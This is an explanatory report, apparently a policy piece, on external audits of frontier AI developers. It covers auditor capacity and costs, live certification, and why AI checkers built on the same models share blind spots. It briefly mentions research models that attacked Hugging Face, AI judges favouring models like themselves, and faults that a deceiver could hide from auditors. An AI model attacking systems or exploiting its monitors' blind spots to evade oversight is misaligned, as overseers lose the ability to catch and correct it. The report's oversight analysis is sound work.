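Six companies have each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Most of the organisations able to do the work are small, and nobody publishes a count of qualified auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI models, has twelve members (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small.

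Developers also tend to pick the same evaluators. METR has six people working inside Anthropic and is one of the four assessors OpenAI signed in November, along with Apollo Research and Goodfire, as Mowshowitz reports. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it isn't, partly because METR is "not sufficiently staffed". Six people can find the weak points in a risk report, but they can't follow everything a company of Anthropic's size does.

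An audit team also needs the right mix of skills. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that the team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people combine technical knowledge with experience of governance, and that AI companies often hire them away. Brundage told Kahn that he would build "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. Brundage and colleagues would also train graduate students and professors as part-time auditors.

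Accounting and security firms could supply many more people, but not all of them could judge an AI model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified. She runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict entry rules, but she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors can assess every part of an AI system.

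### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues give rough costs for their four assurance levels, and stress that the figures are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several years, or continuous | Several million dollars a year |

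Large developers can easily afford this. A $1 million audit would cost Harrow 0.02 per cent of its $5 billion revenue.

The money doesn't pay for many people, however. AVERI, Brundage's institute, told Kahn that it needed $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. AVERI doesn't conduct audits, but it hires people with skills similar to auditors'. At that rate, $1 million pays for a little over two years of one person's work, and a team of ten would use it up in about eleven weeks. A team that mirrored Harrow's developers role for role would probably cost several times as much.

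Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure how much auditing the field can do and how fast that capacity is growing, and to publish the results at least quarterly. Lawmakers could then avoid requiring more audits than auditors can do properly, since too much demand would encourage auditors to cut corners.

### Conclusions that expire

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. METR's most detailed study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. An auditor who started a study of that length on the day of GPT-5.6's release would have finished at about the time GPT-6 Astra came out.

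A model could also become more dangerous between releases without any change to its weights, for example if Harrow loosens a filter or lets Harrow-3 browse the web. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. Harrow has to warn the auditor of coming changes, and if a condition no longer holds, the certificate drops to a lower level or carries a warning until the auditor has reviewed the change.

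Auditors would keep the work manageable by checking some things more often than others. They would examine slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review, and software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. If Harrow gave its model web access, the auditor would have to reassess the risk of misuse but would not need to repeat last spring's interviews about management.

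Some auditors have begun to repeat their tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the insurer AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing may still be too slow for a frontier developer. If Harrow has a 10 per cent chance each week of making a change that undermines the auditor's opinion, the chance that the opinion still holds after 13 weeks is 0.9^13, or about 25 per cent.

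Testing only finished models also misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from this conclusion because it hopes to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, but the example supports the argument, since the research models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released.

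### Letting AI do the checking

AI tools could do much of this extra work. They can read every log instead of a sample, repeat tests overnight and watch for changes at weekends. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures where they can, as long as people can inspect how the automation works. They also suggest that an AI tool could summarise material too secret for an auditor to read directly.

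Some checks are already too large for people to do. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security incidents, its first scan picked out 9.2 million. Reviewing those at one minute each would have taken a person about 153,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude instead, so Claude was checking other Claude models for misbehaviour.

The main weakness of AI auditors is that a model built on the same technology as the one it checks tends to make the same mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Ghanem and Al-Bander use two formulas from statistics to show how much weaker.

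Suppose checker A misses a fault with probability *pA* and checker B with probability *pB*. The correlation ρ describes how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if both always miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

The first part is the chance that both checkers miss a fault if they are independent, and the rest is the extra risk from shared mistakes. If each checker misses 20 per cent of faults and the checkers are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent. Out of 100 faults, A misses 20. An independent B would catch 16 of those, but a B with a correlation of 0.5 would catch only 8.

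Adding more checkers of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If *n* checkers all have the same correlation with one another, they provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five auditors at a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Checkers | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
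| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number never reaches two, however many auditors there are.

#### How much do real models overlap?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8 per cent.

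*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labels for online shopping, found that 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. Using different vendors therefore helps, but much of the overlap remains. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 open models from five families and found that mixing families lowered the correlation "but not the blind spot".

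None of these studies involved an audit, so AI auditors' mistakes could be more or less correlated than the studies found. The correlation is also hard to measure in a real audit, because counting shared mistakes requires knowing the right answers. An oversight body could instead plant known faults in test files and count how many each tool finds.

More accurate checkers can make up for some overlap in the faults they miss. If two checkers each miss 2 per cent of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 1 per cent of faults get past both. With two independent checkers who each miss 20 per cent, 4 per cent get past both. An oversight body therefore shouldn't choose a poor model just because it comes from another company. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that AI judges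 favoured models similar to themselves. The remaining faults may be ones that every good model misses, and someone who wanted to deceive the auditors would look for those.

#### The 5.9 per cent result

Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the same reasoning to an ordinary internal audit in which a second agent from the same model family repeats the first agent's checks. They estimated that the audit finds and reports 5.9 per cent of the faults that the first agent missed but the provider's logs could reveal.

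This is a calculation, not a field measurement. It depends on three assumed values:

- The first agent misses 10 per cent of faults.
- For 90 per cent of those misses, the cause is one that the two agents share, so the second agent misses the fault too.
- When the second agent catches a fault, the internal team reports it 60 per cent of the time.

The second agent then catches 9.9 per cent of the faults that the first one missed, and multiplying this by 0.6 gives 5.9 per cent. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the last two assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. They left out faults the human team might find by itself, so the figure understates what a team that does its own testing could achieve.

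The comparison between set-ups is more useful than the exact figure. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same AI family finds and reports only 8.9 per cent of these faults. A second agent from a different vendor catches 50.9 per cent of what the first one missed, compared with 9.9 per cent for one from the same vendor. An outside auditor who checks Harrow-3 with Harrow-3 therefore spends a lot and adds very little protection.

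Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend using an ordinary program for important checks where possible. A short program that compares two hashes or adds up chip-hours shares no model with Harrow-3. It detects only what its programmer specified, but persuasive explanations have no effect on it.

### What should stay with people

**Choosing the questions.** An AI tool can run the intrusion test thousands of times without anyone asking whether the test still resembles a real attack. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI laboratory Transluce, told Krywko that reading random samples of a model's conversations isn't enough either, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

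People should redo the checks that an opinion depends on, and they should include some files that the AI tool marked as clean, because its shared mistakes will be there. This work is manageable. If the tool is wrong about 1 per cent of the files it marks as clean, a random sample of 300 of them will very probably include an error, and checking that sample takes 100 hours at 20 minutes a file.

People share blind spots too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, probably because some problems are hard for everyone. Kohli's figures suggest that people's mistakes overlap less than AI models' do, since human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But a majority of people also decided which answers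 were right, so any mistake that most of them made wasn't counted.

**Signing or withholding the opinion.** Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems suggest problems and gather evidence at every level of audit. But the named person who signs can lose their licence or reputation, so they have a reason to ask awkward questions first. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. The signatory also needs the power to refuse. A signature means little if Harrow's release date is fixed and the auditor's employer expects the auditor to sign by Friday.

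### Does human review become a formality?

Sceptics can argue that people with so little time to check an AI tool's work will approve whatever it produces. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have seven days to sign an opinion on a developer's planned corrections. If AI tools had produced 2,000 findings and the signatory worked 40 hours that week, they could spend an average of 72 seconds on each finding. *Great Models Think Alike* warns that people may defer more to AI oversight as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are harder to find. Even METR's expert investigators at OpenAI were slow to notice that one of their AI agents had missed a large amount of data.

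False alarms make this worse. Suppose an AI tool reads a million transcripts, of which 100 contain a serious fault. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the transcripts without a serious fault. The reviewers receive about 10,100 warnings, of which more than 99 per cent are false, so they will soon start to skim. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate, wherever anyone has measured them.

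One reply is that people can sample the routine findings instead of reading them all, and spend most of their time on the few that would change the opinion. This works if someone protects that time, but a busy firm will be tempted to cut it.

An oversight body can test whether reviewers really check an AI tool's draft by adding 20 false findings and counting how many they remove. If they remove only two, their signatures are a formality. The body could also publish how often signatories overrule their tools. Financial auditors have been slow to make such checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the UK's audit regulator reviewed the six largest firms and found no formal monitoring of how automated tools affected audit quality.

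Developers could also slow down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow how quickly it makes models more capable. He wanted outside evaluators partly so that others could verify the slowdown. If Harrow had to wait for the auditor's signature before each major release, the auditor would have time to read the evidence, but Harrow would lose money every week it waited and would press the auditor to hurry. Illinois's law requires only one audit a year, so Harrow could release several models between signatures.
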